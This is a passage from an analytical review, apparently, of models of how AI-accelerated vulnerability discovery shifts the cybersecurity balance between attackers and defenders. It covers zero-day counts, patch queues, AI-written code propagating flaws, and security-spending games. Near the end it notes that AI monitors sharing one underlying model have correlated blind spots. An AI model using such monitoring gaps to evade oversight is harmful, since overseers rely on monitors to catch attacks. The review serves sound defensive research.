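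The last condition holds when success is measured by the number of zero-days, but that may be the wrong measure, because an attacker can use any flaw the defender hasn't fixed, and one may be enough. When each side has found exactly eight of the ten flaws, the attacker expects only 1.6 zero-days but has a 98 percent chance of having at least one. With nine finds each, the chance is still 90 percent. If the attacker needs only one zero-day, growth barely helps the defender until both sides have found nearly all the flaws. The problem is worse in large programs. If a program has 1,000 flaws and each side finds 900, the attacker still expects 90 zero-days.

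Defenders do better when an attack needs several flaws at once, as Stuxnet did. If each side has found eight of ten flaws, an attacker who needs any two zero-days has them 62 percent of the time. If each has found nine, the attacker never does, because the defender has missed only one. Requiring an intruder to break through several layers of security can therefore bring the turning point closer without reducing the number of flaws in the software.

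### When both sides find the same flaws

A vulnerability that both sides find is not a zero-day, so overlap between their finds helps the defender. If c is the chance that the defender has found a flaw the attacker knows, then

E[S] = min(N, A) × (1 − c)

Suppose the attacker and defender each find five of ten flaws, and c is the chance that the defender has also found any given flaw the attacker found. If their searches are unrelated, c is 0.5 and the attacker expects 2.5 zero-days, meaning flaws the defender hasn't found. If c rises to 0.8 while each side still finds five flaws, the attacker expects one zero-day. If c rises to 1, the attacker expects none.

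Overlap arises whenever some flaws are easier to find than others. For example, suppose that five of the ten flaws are easy and five are hard, and that each side finds each easy flaw with probability 0.8 and each hard one with probability 0.2. Each side still finds five on average, but the attacker's expected number of zero-days falls from 2.5 to 1.6. This is because the attacker finds mostly easy flaws, which the defender is likely to find too.

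AI could increase the overlap in what attackers and defenders find, especially if both sides search with the same few models. Garfinkel and Dafoe think this increase could conceivably cancel the attacker's early gains from growth, so they call the short-run effect of automation ambiguous. Defenders would benefit less against an attacker with an unusual tool, because defenders who rely on similar models are likely to share blind spots.

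*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) notes that the value of reporting a flaw depends on the chance that attackers would have exploited it before another well-meaning searcher reported it. If ten companies run the same tool on the same program, they may pay for ten searches and find little more than one search would. Adding up their budgets to estimate D would therefore overstate the defense.

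### Rescorla's case against hunting for flaws

Some security researchers doubt that defenders gain much by searching for flaws. Rescorla (2004), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, assumed that people find flaws in more or less random order. Under that assumption, the chance that someone else will find the same flaw as a researcher is at most the share of the program's flaws that anyone ever finds. If a program has far more flaws than people find during its lifetime, that chance is close to zero, so fixing the flaw removes one that attackers would probably never have found.

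Rescorla's reasoning describes the low-effort end of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve, as they acknowledge. If a program has 1,000 flaws and each side finds 10, the attacker expects 9.9 zero-days, compared with 10 if the defender had not searched at all. If both sides double their efforts and find 20 each, the attacker expects 19.6. But a defender who finds 500 of the flaws halves the attacker's total. Rescorla's reasoning is therefore compatible with Garfinkel and Dafoe's long-run optimism, and which of them applies to a program depends on the share of its flaws that defenders find.

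Rescorla also considered a cost that is missing from the zero-day model. Announcing a flaw and its patch tells every attacker about it, and many users install patches late. Let p be the chance that attackers would otherwise find the flaw themselves. Let C_pub be the cost of attacks after the announcement, and C_priv the extra cost if attackers find the flaw first and use it secretly for a while. Reporting the flaw reduces the expected damage only if

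p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If attacks after the announcement cost $10 million and the secret ones would add $1 million, p must be above 91 percent to justify reporting a flaw. If automatic updates cut the cost after the announcement to $1 million, p only has to exceed 50 percent. The argument against reporting flaws therefore depends largely on slow patching, and Rescorla recommended wider use of automatic patches.

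The first part of the argument depends on low overlap, meaning that different people rarely find the same bugs. When a critic on a mailing list objected that they often do, Rescorla agreed that the frequency was an open question. Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, soon reported that independent searchers found the same flaws in Microsoft products too often to ignore. If so, p is higher than we would expect if people searched at random in a huge pool of flaws.

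Rescorla also applied the conclusion only to routine reporting of new flaws of familiar kinds, and acknowledged that research into automatic discovery could well be worthwhile. This exception matters here because automatic discovery that takes little effort could move defenders from finding 1 percent of the flaws to finding most of them.

### How many flaws are there?

In the model, the turning point comes at a certain share of N, and nobody knows N for a large program. A defender who has found 500 flaws is at the peak of the curve if there are 1,000 and has barely started if there are 50,000, but can't tell which from the number of finds alone.

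Analysts can estimate N from the overlap between two separate searches. If two teams each find 100 flaws and 20 of these are the same, each team has found a fifth of the other's flaws. If the searches were unrelated, each team has probably found about a fifth of all flaws, which suggests a total of about 500. But if the teams found the same flaws because they used similar tools or because some flaws were easy to find, the true total is higher, and an analyst who ignores this will think saturation is closer than it is.

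Flaws that differ greatly in difficulty can also produce more than one peak. Suppose the version of the model with diminishing returns has ten hard flaws in addition to its ten easy ones, and the hard flaws take 100 times as much effort to find. At 7 units of effort on each side, the attacker expects 2.6 zero-days, nearly all of them easy flaws. That number falls to 0.6 at 60 units, then rises to 2.5 at about 690 units as both sides begin to find many of the hard flaws. An observer at 60 units might reasonably conclude that the defender had won. A new AI model might start such a second rise if it can find kinds of flaws that earlier tools could not.

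### New code brings new flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe's long-run prediction depends on defenders finding most of the flaws in their systems faster than new ones appear. Programs differ widely in how fast they change. Ozment and Schechter (2006) found in *Milk or Wine* that 61 percent of the lines of code in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its attention to security, stayed the same through the seven and a half years they studied. AI may make other software change faster, since Lohn expects AI to increase the amount of code that needs protection.

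A second worked variation shows how much this matters. Let programmers add v new flaws a year. Each flaw disappears when its code goes out of use, which happens at rate u, or when the defender finds it. Both sides find any given flaw at rate e. In the long run, the attacker holds on average

v × e / ((e + u) × (2e + u))

zero-days at any one time. The table assumes that code stays in use for five years on average, so u is 0.2 per year. Each row makes both sides' searches ten times faster. In the middle column programmers add 100 flaws a year throughout, while in the last column the number of new flaws also rises tenfold with each row.

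| Average time each side needs to find a given flaw | Zero-days held, with 100 new flaws a year | Zero-days held, with new flaws rising as fast as search speed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 38 | 38 |
| 5 years | 83 | 830 |
| 6 months | 22 | 2,200 |
| 18 days | 2.5 | 2,500 |

With a steady supply of new flaws, growth still helps attackers first and defenders later. The turning point now depends on how quickly each side can search compared with how long code stays in use. If the supply of flaws grows as fast as search speed does, the number of zero-days climbs and then levels off, and growth never starts to help defenders.

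The flat part of the last column resembles a result in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026). In one of its examples, AI speeds up attack and defense fourfold, but the long-run distribution of open vulnerabilities stays the same because vulnerabilities also arrive faster. Predicting that defenders will eventually win therefore requires predicting how many flaws AI-written code will contain, which can't be inferred from how well either side searches for them.

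### Who finds the flaw first?

Garfinkel and Dafoe's contest has a single round. Each side searches for flaws, and their finds are compared only at the end. A flaw that both sides find counts as harmless, even if the attacker found it months before the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect that using several rounds would not usually change the pattern, but they did not explore this in depth.

Growth does change the pattern for some kinds of attack. Suppose a program goes on sale with ten flaws and both sides start searching at the same speed. As in the Tullock model of research races, the attacker wins the race to each flaw half the time, so it eventually gets to five of the ten first, on average. If both sides search ten times faster, the attacker still gets five, and gets them sooner, but the time before the defender finds the same flaw falls to a tenth of what it was. That helps a great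 deal against spies who need to stay inside a network for months, though it may not help at all against a thief who can copy a database in an hour.

The original model fits best when the defender can search the software before the attacker has access to it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* describes how Google used AI to find a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine, and fixed it before the release. A defender who finds every flaw at that stage leaves none to exploit. This gives makers of new software an advantage that users of old software don't have, even if both have the same tools.

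The model also assumes that defenders fix a flaw as soon as they find it. In practice, someone has to write the patch and users have to install it, and AI may speed up these steps much less than the search for flaws. In one of the models in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), the expected number of exploits per vulnerability stays finite only if attacker activity grows more slowly than both discovery and patching.

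## What if fixing flaws is slower than finding them?

After the defender finds a flaw, it joins a list of flaws waiting for patches, and attackers can keep exploiting it until the defender patches it. Ismail Cosandal of the University of Maryland and three colleagues model this delay in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* with queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. They calculate the average number of times attackers exploit a flaw before it is patched.

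### From new flaw to patch

The main example has the following rates. The unit of time is arbitrary, but weeks make it easier to picture.

- Programmers create 0.8 new flaws a week.
- The defender discovers each flaw at a rate of 0.25 a week, so discovery takes four weeks on average.
- Discovered flaws join a queue. The defender patches them in order, at a rate of one a week.
- Attackers gather on each unpatched flaw. Newcomers arrive at 0.4 a week, and each attacker already there attracts others at 0.4 a week, as might happen when criminals sell or share an exploit.
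- Each attacker exploits the flaw once and then leaves, at a rate of 0.25 a week.

Attacker growth is attraction minus exit, here 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15. The defender can patch one flaw a week, but new flaws take up 0.8 of that capacity, leaving an effective patching rate of 0.2. A flaw therefore spends an average of 1/0.2, or five weeks, in the queue, although its own patch takes only one week.

The expected number of exploits per flaw is finite only if attackers grow more slowly than both discovery and effective patching. In the example, 0.15 is below both 0.25 and 0.2. Let r be attacker growth, w effective patching, d discovery, n the arrival of newcomers and x the exit rate. Then

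exploits per flaw = (x × n / r) × ((G − 1)/r − 1/w − 1/d)

where G = d × w / ((w − r) × (d − r)). In the example G is 10, and the formula gives 0.667 × (60 − 5 − 4), or 34.

The expected number of exploits per flaw rises steeply near the limit. If programmers created 0.84 flaws a week instead of 0.8, the formula would give about 166, and at 0.85 the number would be infinite.

### Doubling both sides

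In the second example, AI doubles the abilities of both sides. Attackers arrive and attract others twice as fast, and the defender discovers and patches flaws twice as fast. New flaws still appear at a rate of 0.8 a week, and attackers still leave at a rate of 0.25.

Effective patching rises from 0.2 to 1.2 because the defender has much more capacity left over after dealing with new flaws. Discovery rises only from 0.25 to 0.5. Attacker growth rises from 0.15 to 0.55 and now exceeds discovery, so the expected number of exploits per flaw has no upper limit.

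This doesn't mean that attackers exploit any particular flaw infinitely often. A few flaws stay hidden for a very long time, and as that time increases, the number of attackers per flaw grows faster than such flaws become rare. The table applies the paper's formulas to flaws with different lifetimes, but only the last row is a result from the paper.

| | Before | After doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Average weeks until discovery | 4 | 2 |
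| Average weeks in the queue | 5 | 0.8 |
| Exploits of a flaw open for the median time | 4.3 | 0.8 |
| Exploits of a flaw that outlasts 99% of flaws | 380 | 185 |
| Exploits of a flaw that outlasts 99.9% | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Exploits of a flaw that outlasts 99.99% | 14,000 | 30,000 |
| Average over all flaws | 34 | unbounded |

Doubling both sides' abilities therefore reduces the number of exploits for all but about one flaw in a thousand. This would help a defender who mostly suffers from ordinary flaws, but it might hurt a defender if a single long-hidden flaw could ruin them.

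The model is also less realistic in the bottom rows, because it assumes that a flaw's lifetime doesn't depend on how many attackers are using it. Thousands of break-ins through the same flaw would normally attract attention, and the defender would move that flaw to the front of the queue, which would cut off the long tail that makes the average infinite.

### Which steps does AI speed up?

The second example's result depends on keeping the exit rate and the supply of new flaws unchanged. The last three rows below are checks made with the paper's formula and don't appear in the paper.

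| Change from the first example | Exploits per flaw | Exploits per week |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 27 |
| Attack and defense double, exit and new flaws don't | unbounded | unbounded |
| Exit doubles as well | 6.6 | 5.3 |
| Every rate doubles, including new flaws | 34 | 54 |
| As in the second row, but with the defender's capacity rebalanced | 3.8 | 3.0 |

Better tools would probably also help attackers exploit flaws faster, so it seems reasonable to double the exit rate. In this model, the crowd then empties sooner and attacker growth falls to 0.3. But 6.6 is probably too optimistic, because real attackers often don't leave after one success. In a 2026 campaign that the paper cites, one attacker used hundreds of AI agents to exploit flaws in PaperCut, a print management program, and compromised at least 440 installations.

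Doubling every rate doesn't change the number of exploits per flaw. The same is true of any model that consists only of rates, because doubling them all makes the same events happen in the same proportions in half the time. The 6.6 in the third row has a similar explanation. Doubling every rate except that of new flaws is equivalent to halving the rate of new flaws and then doubling every rate.

However, victims still suffer twice as many exploits per calendar week. In the earlier model from *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, a fourfold acceleration likewise quadruples the number of exploits per unit of time. If the defender doesn't speed up, that number rises more than sixfold.

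The last row concerns how the defender divides its effort. The paper proves that, for a fixed sum of the discovery and patching rates, the defender does best when discovery is as fast as effective patching. In the doubled example, that means setting both to 0.85. The expected number of exploits then falls from infinity to 3.8 with no extra capacity. This assumes that the defender can turn patching capacity into discovery one for one, which is unlikely when different people do the two jobs. Still, the result was infinite partly because the defender kept putting most of its capacity into patching after discovery had become the bottleneck.

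### When attackers lose interest

In the paper's second model, each attacker attracts fewer others as time passes, and no newcomers arrive independently. The expected number of exploits per flaw is then always finite. With the rates above, and the speed at which this attraction fades taken from one of the paper's illustrations, doubling both sides' abilities lowers that number from 1.9 to 1.4. If the attraction faded slowly enough, the doubling would hurt the defender again.

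The same change in AI can therefore help or harm the defender, depending on how long attackers stay interested in a flaw. The assumption about attackers' interest matters more with real patching times, which the earlier paper found to be heavy-tailed, meaning that very long delays are much more common than in the October model. With such delays, *any* steady exponential growth in attackers makes the expected number of exploits infinite, so the condition would no longer separate good defenders from bad ones.

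### A wave or a permanent backlog?

The queue model describes a long-run average and leaves out the flaws that have built up in existing software. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) distinguishes the temporary backlog that can form when faster search pushes many old flaws into the queue at once from the lasting one that can form when new flaws keep arriving faster than staff can repair them.

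An example based on Faghani's equations shows how a backlog of unrepaired flaws can be temporary or permanent. A company's software contains 1,000 undiscovered flaws. Each week its programmers add 10, its staff find 10, and the company can repair up to 20. Then AI makes the search ten times faster. The staff find about 96 flaws in the first week, and the backlog peaks at about 580 after 22 weeks. But as the staff find flaws, fewer remain hidden, and in the long run they can't find flaws faster than programmers add them. Weekly finds therefore fall back toward 10, and the backlog clears after about 90 weeks. If AI had also raised the number of new flaws to 25 a week, the backlog would never clear, because the company can repair only 20.

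Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects this problem, at least temporarily. It has told organizations to prepare for a surge of urgent updates as AI uncovers hidden flaws, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*.

Software makers seem to have kept up so far with the flaws that outsiders can observe. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave a group of large American firms early access to a model that is unusually good at finding flaws. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, tested whether repair then became the bottleneck. The firms disclosed many more flaws than before but took no longer to fix those that an outside program reported. The estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 percent. Distributors of the Linux operating system, who had no access to the model, also passed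 on fixes as quickly as before.

Mosk notes that these measurements cover only flaws that firms have fixed and disclosed. Anthropic reported that participants found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, but disclosures rose by only about 470 a month. There may be a long queue of unfixed or undisclosed flaws that outsiders can't see. The study also can't show when users installed the patches.

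### Can a defender ever finish?

A defender eventually covers any finite attack surface if every remaining attack can still be found and repairs work and last. Majumdar and Chavan's theorems also give an upper limit on how long that is likely to take. The attacks they model are inputs that manipulate an AI system, but the argument also applies to ordinary flaws that meet the same conditions.

If there are N attacks and each remaining one has at least a chance e of discovery in every round of testing, the chance that any attack remains after t rounds is at most

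N × (1 − e)^t

If there are 1,000 attacks and each round of searching has a 1 percent chance of finding each one, the defender can be 99 percent sure of having found them all after about 1,150 rounds. With a million attacks, this would take about 1,840 rounds, or 60 percent more. But if the hardest of the original 1,000 attacks to find has only a 0.1 percent chance of being found each round, reaching the same confidence takes about 11,500 rounds. Hard-to-find attacks therefore slow the defender more than a large number of attacks does, as long as the chance of finding each attack doesn't fall as the number grows.

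If the attack surface grows forever, some attack always remains, but that attack may not be possible yet. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that a system is vulnerable today.

If five new attacks become possible each round and every open attack has a 1 percent chance of being discovered in each round, an attack stays open for 100 rounds on average, so about 500 are open at any one time in the long run. Doubling both the supply of attacks and the chance of discovery still leaves about 500, just as doubling every rate did in the queue. Doubling only the chance of discovery leaves about 250.

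The theorems still hold if repairs sometimes fail, though the defender needs about twice as long if only half the repairs work. They no longer hold if new repairs undo earlier ones, so Majumdar and Chavan suggest keeping a collection of past attacks and checking every update against all of them.

### Code that AI writes

Software under constant development resembles the growing surface, and AI may make it grow faster. If AI triples the amount of new code and halves the number of flaws per line, the number of new flaws still rises by half. In the queue's first example, 1.2 new flaws would then appear each week but only one could be patched, so the backlog would grow forever.

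Old flaws can also produce new ones. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave AI coding agents the same tasks in projects that differed only in whether similar existing code was secure. Across 20 pairs of tasks from real C and C++ projects, the share of secure solutions was on average 35 percentage points lower when the existing code was insecure. The drop was only about 3 points when agents built new web applications beside insecure ones. When asked to review their flawed code, the agents identified the flaw about 70 percent of the time, so such reviews could catch many of the copied flaws.

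The queueing model has no such feedback, because its new flaws arrive at a fixed rate. Suppose, as an illustration, that each open flaw leads agents to write another 0.01 flaws a week. The first example has about seven open flaws on average, so this adds little at first. But if chance pushes the number above 20, new flaws arrive faster than the defender can patch them, and the backlog tends to keep growing. Copying can also help defenders, since Sun and colleagues found that secure neighboring code made new code safer. A repair today may therefore prevent flaws later.

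AI-written repairs can also add flaws. Surikov (2026), in *Securing AI-Generated Code*, had four Claude models repair their own short Python programs. Depending on the model and the information it received, 15 to 22 percent of repairs introduced at least one new kind of warning from automated scanners, although the total number of warnings fell by about half. If each patch in the queue's first example added 0.2 new flaws on average, the 0.8 original flaws a week would require 0.8/(1 − 0.2), or one patch a week, which is the defender's entire capacity. Not all scanner warnings are real flaws, and each of Surikov's repairs covered a whole program, so the true number of new flaws per patch could be quite different.

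Writing software with fewer flaws avoids these problems. In the first example, halving the number of new flaws cuts exploits per flaw from 34 to 6.6. Computer Weekly reported that the British agency has asked software makers to adopt memory safety, which rules out a common class of programming errors.

### Systems that are hard to update

Old equipment, such as a factory controller that runs the same program for twenty years, gains few new flaws, so its attack surface is close to finite. But the coverage theorem still doesn't apply if nobody can install the repairs.

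Finding flaws faster helps a system's owner only a little if fixes must wait for a planned shutdown. If a factory takes four months on average to learn of a flaw and then waits six months for the next shutdown to fix it, finding flaws ten times faster cuts the exposure from 10 months to 6.4. An attacker who doesn't need a shutdown could benefit from the full speedup.

People may also test old software less as the years pass. Majumdar and Chavan show that a flaw will still be repaired eventually if the chance of discovering it doesn't decline too quickly. If the chance of finding a flaw is 1/2 in the first round, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, someone will eventually find it. If the chances are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, there is an even chance that nobody ever will.

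Owners can instead make flaws harder to reach. Lee (2026), in *Securing the unpatchable in an age of AI-driven vulnerabilities*, expects AI to find flaws that are effectively impossible to patch, and recommends monitoring and segmentation (dividing a network so that an intruder can't move freely through it). In the queueing model, such barriers would slow attacker growth. In the doubled example, cutting both arrivals and attraction by a tenth would reduce attacker growth to 0.47, just below the discovery rate, and the expected number of exploits would be about 20 instead of infinite.

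Where repair is possible, segmentation may be a weaker remedy. Faghani simulated 260 connected systems with the search for flaws sped up eightfold. The final risk score was 0.83 with segmentation, 0.66 with doubled repair capacity and 0.62 with both, although the paper's abstract suggests that segmentation can do more than faster repair. For systems that no longer receive updates, the UK NCSC advises replacing them or bringing them back under vendor support, according to Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns*.

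## How do attackers and defenders change their spending in response?

The models of searching and patching fix each side's effort in advance. In practice, a company that expects more attacks may buy more protection, and criminals who face better protection may change their methods, pick another victim or give up. These reactions can cancel the direct effect of better AI or add to it.

### From a fixed threat to one that responds

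The simplest models of security spending have no attacker who makes decisions. Gordon and Loeb, in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a firm should pay to protect a set of data against a fixed threat. In the notation of *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a guide to their model, v is the chance of a breach under current conditions, L is the loss it would cause, and s(z, v) is the chance that remains after the firm spends z. The firm's net benefit is

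(v − s(z, v)) × L − z

In the model, sensible spending is typically at most 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the expected loss vL. This limit appears in a simple case where every dollar removes the same fraction of the remaining risk. Let x be the expected loss, in dollars, that the first dollar removes. If x is above 1, the best budget is a share ln(x)/x of vL, which never exceeds 1/e. For a firm with an expected loss of $5 million, that is $1.8 million when x is 2.7 but only $750,000 when x is 20. Better defensive tools raise x, so against a fixed threat, AI should raise security budgets at first and lower them later, while losses keep falling.

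The 37 percent limit depends on the shape of s. *Cost-Benefits, Incentives, and Knowing What to Do* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2006) reported that the researcher Jan Willemson had challenged the limit. For example, suppose a $4 million system would remove a firm's $5 million expected loss, and half the system would remove half of it. The firm should then buy the whole system, which costs 80 percent of the expected loss.

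Ebel and Mitra (2023), in *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions*, keep the defender from Gordon and Loeb's model but add an attacker who also weighs costs against gains. Their model, adapted from a Cold War model of weapons deployment, is a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a plan and the other then reacts. In this model, a dollar spent on defense stops some attacks and also makes others not worth trying.

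A defender doesn't always spend more when the attacker gets stronger. If the gang's costs fell while the hospital still paid $1 per unit of effort, the ransomware gang with $1 million to gain and the hospital with $10 million to lose would respond as follows in the basic Tullock equilibrium.

| Gang's cost per unit of effort | Hospital spends | Gang spends | Gang's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
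| $1 | $830,000 | $83,000 | 9% |
| 10 cents | $2.5 million | $250,000 | 50% |
| 1 cent | $830,000 | $83,000 | 91% |

Both sides spend most when they are evenly matched. In the last row, the hospital cuts its budget because another dollar would achieve little. *Strategic Cyberwarfare* (Lillethun and Sharma, 2024) finds a similar pattern in a two-country model, where spending is most intense when both countries value success about equally. A falling security budget can therefore mean either that a defender is winning or that it has given up.

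### When attack AI wears down defenses

In *The Adversarial Discount*, a paper from May 2026, James Bono lets AI help the attacker in two ways. It makes attacks stronger, and it wears down defenses already in place, for instance by finding ways around a detection system. On a single system the chance of a breach is

q = q0 h(a) / (q0 h(a) + (1 − q0)(1 + δ(a) d s))

This is a Tullock contest with m equal to 1, so it is simpler to read as odds:

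odds = q0/(1 − q0) × h(a)/(1 + δ(a) d s)

Here a and d measure how intensively the attacker and the defender use AI, and q0 is the chance of a breach when neither uses it. The attacker's strength, h(a), starts at 1 and rises with diminishing returns. The effectiveness of defensive AI, δ(a), starts at δ0 and falls as the attacker uses more AI. The defender's capacity to process signals that can reveal an intruder, such as alerts and login records, is s.

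Suppose q0 is 20 percent, d is 2 and δ0 s is 4. If the attacker uses no AI, the chance of a breach is 2.7 percent. If the attacker's AI doubles h, the chance rises to 5.3 percent. If it also cuts δ to a quarter of δ0, the chance rises to 14 percent.

Bono compares the two sides by dividing the effect of a little more attack AI by the effect of a little more defensive AI:

R = h′(a)(1 + δ(a) d s)/(h(a) δ(a) s) + |δ′(a)| d/δ(a)

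The primes stand for rates of change. The first term is the attacker's gain from stronger attacks, and the second is the gain from wearing down defenses. If R is above 1, a small increase in AI helps the attacker more than the same increase helps the defender.

The second term is proportional to d, because an attacker can only wear down defenses that exist. The first term also grows with d, because defensive AI has diminishing returns. For example, if h(a) is √(1 + 2a) and δ(a) is δ0/(1 + 2a), then R is 0.25 + 3d before the attacker uses any AI. The defender starts with four times the attacker's effect per unit, but loses this lead when d reaches 0.25.

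More defensive AI doesn't necessarily backfire, because it lowers the chance of a breach at any given level of attack AI. It also eventually lowers the attacker's reward for adapting, after first raising it. In the example, the payoff from a first small amount of attack AI rises by about 28 percent as d grows from 0 to 0.15, but falls to about a quarter below its starting level by the time d reaches 1. Bono reports the same rise and fall in the attacker's best level of AI use.

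R also counts units of AI use, which may have different prices for the two sides. Suppose the defender chooses d to minimize the cost of its AI plus its expected losses, and let c be the cost of one unit of defensive AI. As long as the defender uses any, Bono's formulas make the chance of a breach proportional to

√(c × h(a)/δ(a))

In the example, h doubles and δ falls to a quarter of its earlier value, so h/δ rises eightfold. If a breach costs 50 times as much as a unit of defensive AI, the defender responds by raising d, the amount of defensive AI, from 1.5 to 3.5, but the chance of a breach still rises from 3.5 to 10 percent. It would have stayed at 3.5 percent if c, the price of defensive AI, had also fallen eightfold. AI growth therefore favors the attacker in this model when h/δ rises by a larger factor than c falls. If attack AI becomes strong enough, with h at about 7 in this example,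 the defender does best to stop using defensive AI, much as the outmatched hospital cut its budget.

### From one system to many

Most organizations have many systems to protect, such as email, laptops and cloud servers. Bono's main result concerns the value of R when neither side yet uses AI, which on one system is α/(δ0 s). Here α is h′(0), the strength that the attacker gains from a first unit of AI. With N equally important systems it becomes

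R0 = αN^ρ / [δ0 s(1 + γ(N − 1))]

The two new symbols describe what happens to the defender's signals:

- ρ measures how thinly the defender's processing capacity spreads. At 1, a fixed capacity is divided equally among the systems. At 0, every system has the full capacity.
- γ measures how far signals from one system help to detect attacks on another. At 0 they don't help at all, and at 1 they help as much as the system's own signals.

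Each system has s/N^ρ of processing capacity for its own signals, and each of the other N − 1 systems contributes γ times that amount. Replacing s with this total in the one-system formula gives R0. The table uses α = 1, δ0 s = 4 and ρ = 1.

| Number of systems | R0 without sharing (γ = 0) | R0 with slight sharing (γ = 0.1) | R0 with full sharing (γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
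| 4 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 25 | 2.3 | 0.25 |
| No limit | no limit | 2.5 | 0.25 |

Without sharing, a small increase in AI capability helps the attacker more than the defender once there are more than four systems. Slight sharing raises that threshold only to six, but it keeps R0 from exceeding 2.5. When γ is at least 0.25, R0 never exceeds 1, so the defender in this example needs only a quarter of full sharing to keep its lead.

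However, the result depends as much on ρ as on γ. At ρ = 0, R0 stays at 0.25 for any number of systems even without sharing. Bono expects ρ to be close to 1 when analysts' attention is the bottleneck and closer to 0 when software does the processing. AI that takes over the analysts' work could therefore make sharing less important.

Extra systems can raise the chance of a breach even when R0 is constant. Suppose the defender uses two units of AI on each of ten systems, the attacker uses none, and breaches are independent. The chance that at least one system falls is 73 percent without sharing and 24 percent with full sharing. With 100 systems, it is 94 percent even with full sharing.

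### What the paper proves and what it argues

The formulas for R and R0 follow from Bono's assumptions by algebra. The paper's proof doesn't establish that the contest has at most one equilibrium in which both sides use AI. It inserts the defender's best reply into the attacker's payoff, which describes an attacker who moves first and anticipates the reply, but in the equilibrium the paper defines, each side takes the other's choice as given. A second theorem, that the arms race settles down from any starting point, assumes a single equilibrium.

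Bono also considers attackers who can choose between a simple attack on one system and a stronger, more complex attack across several. The complex attack leaves traces that a defender can connect, so good enough sharing makes the simple attack the more profitable choice. This result assumes that the complex attack is profitable without sharing and becomes unprofitable at some higher level of sharing. Bono expects states with valuable targets to switch to simpler methods instead of leaving.

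The paper acknowledges that it argues for its policy conclusions informally. It claims that organizations overspend on their own protection, because part of the benefit comes from pushing attackers toward others, and contribute too little to shared detection, because most of the benefit goes to others. Bono derives neither claim from a model with several defenders. The model also includes no cost for raising γ. When an attack arrives through a compromised supplier, shared signals can stop only what the attacker does after the initial compromise.

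The paper ends by emphasizing "platform-scale signal aggregation", which favors companies that run large security platforms. It lists no affiliation for its author, Bono, so readers can't tell from the paper whether Bono has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

Relying on one platform also has drawbacks. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), who work in the US Federal Reserve system, point out that AI monitors built on the same underlying model share blind spots. If the errors of any two monitors have a correlation of 0.3, averaging ten monitors cuts the variance of the error to 37 percent of a single monitor's, and adding more can never cut it below 30 percent. A widely used platform is also a more rewarding target, because one successful attack reaches all its customers. Nagaraj and Lee therefore recommend monitors built on different underlying models.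 Bono's formula leaves out these drawbacks and treats more sharing as always better.

### When deterrence costs too much

A defender could in principle make every attack unprofitable. Besides their coverage theorems, Majumdar and Chavan present a game that shows when this is worth paying for. The defender first commits to two speeds, the rate m at which it finds flaws and the rate μ at which it ends a successful break-in. The attacker sees both and chooses how hard to search. The two sides race to find a flaw, so with search effort a and productivity r the attacker wins with probability

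ra / (ra + m)

Let v be the attacker's gain for each unit of time inside the system and cA the cost of a unit of search effort. Searching stops being worthwhile when

m × μ ≥ v × r / cA

The defender can deter the attacker by finding flaws faster, which makes an attack less likely to succeed, or by responding faster, which makes a successful attack less valuable.

In one of Majumdar and Chavan's examples, the speeds m and μ both start at 1, and their product must reach 4 to deter the attacker. Each unit of time the attacker spends inside costs the defender 8. Raising m by one unit costs 1.5, and raising μ by one costs 2. The costs in the table follow from their formulas.

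| Defender's choice | Chance of a break-in | Extra spending | Expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra spending | 50% | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Cheapest overall | 33% | 1.4 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Full deterrence | 0% | 3.4 | 0 | 3.4 |

Full deterrence is better than doing nothing but worse than accepting some break-ins. Going from the second row to the third costs an extra 2.0 and prevents losses of only 1.6.

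Cheaper attacks can change not only how much the defender spends but what the money is for. With lower defense costs, 0.6 for discovery and 1.2 for response, the defender reacts to a fall in the attacker's costs like this:

| Attacker's cost per unit of effort | Extra spending on defense | Chance of a break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 1.6 | 0% |
| 0.6 | 2.6 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 1.7 | 58% |
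| 0.125 | 1.7 | 73% |

At first the defender spends more to keep deterring the attacker. Below a cost of 0.6, it gives up on deterrence and spends mainly on response, which ends break-ins sooner. In the last row, all the extra money goes to response, and the average break-in shortens from 1 unit of time to about 0.4.

With these numbers, deterrence is profitable for the defender if a unit of discovery costs no more than a unit of attack effort. If AI makes both cheaper by the same factor, that condition doesn't change. The result is therefore consistent with the basic Tullock equilibrium, in which unequal cost cuts matter more than equal ones. But the model assumes the attacker can observe how well the defender is protected. An attacker who can't has no reason to avoid well-protected firms.

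### Organizations that attackers used to ignore

Many organizations adjust their security spending slowly and without good information, whereas the analysis so far has assumed that both sides adjust immediately and with good information. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* calls organizations that are slow to adopt security practices "trailing-edge organizations". It cites British government figures showing that only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 19 percent had given staff any cybersecurity training in the past year.

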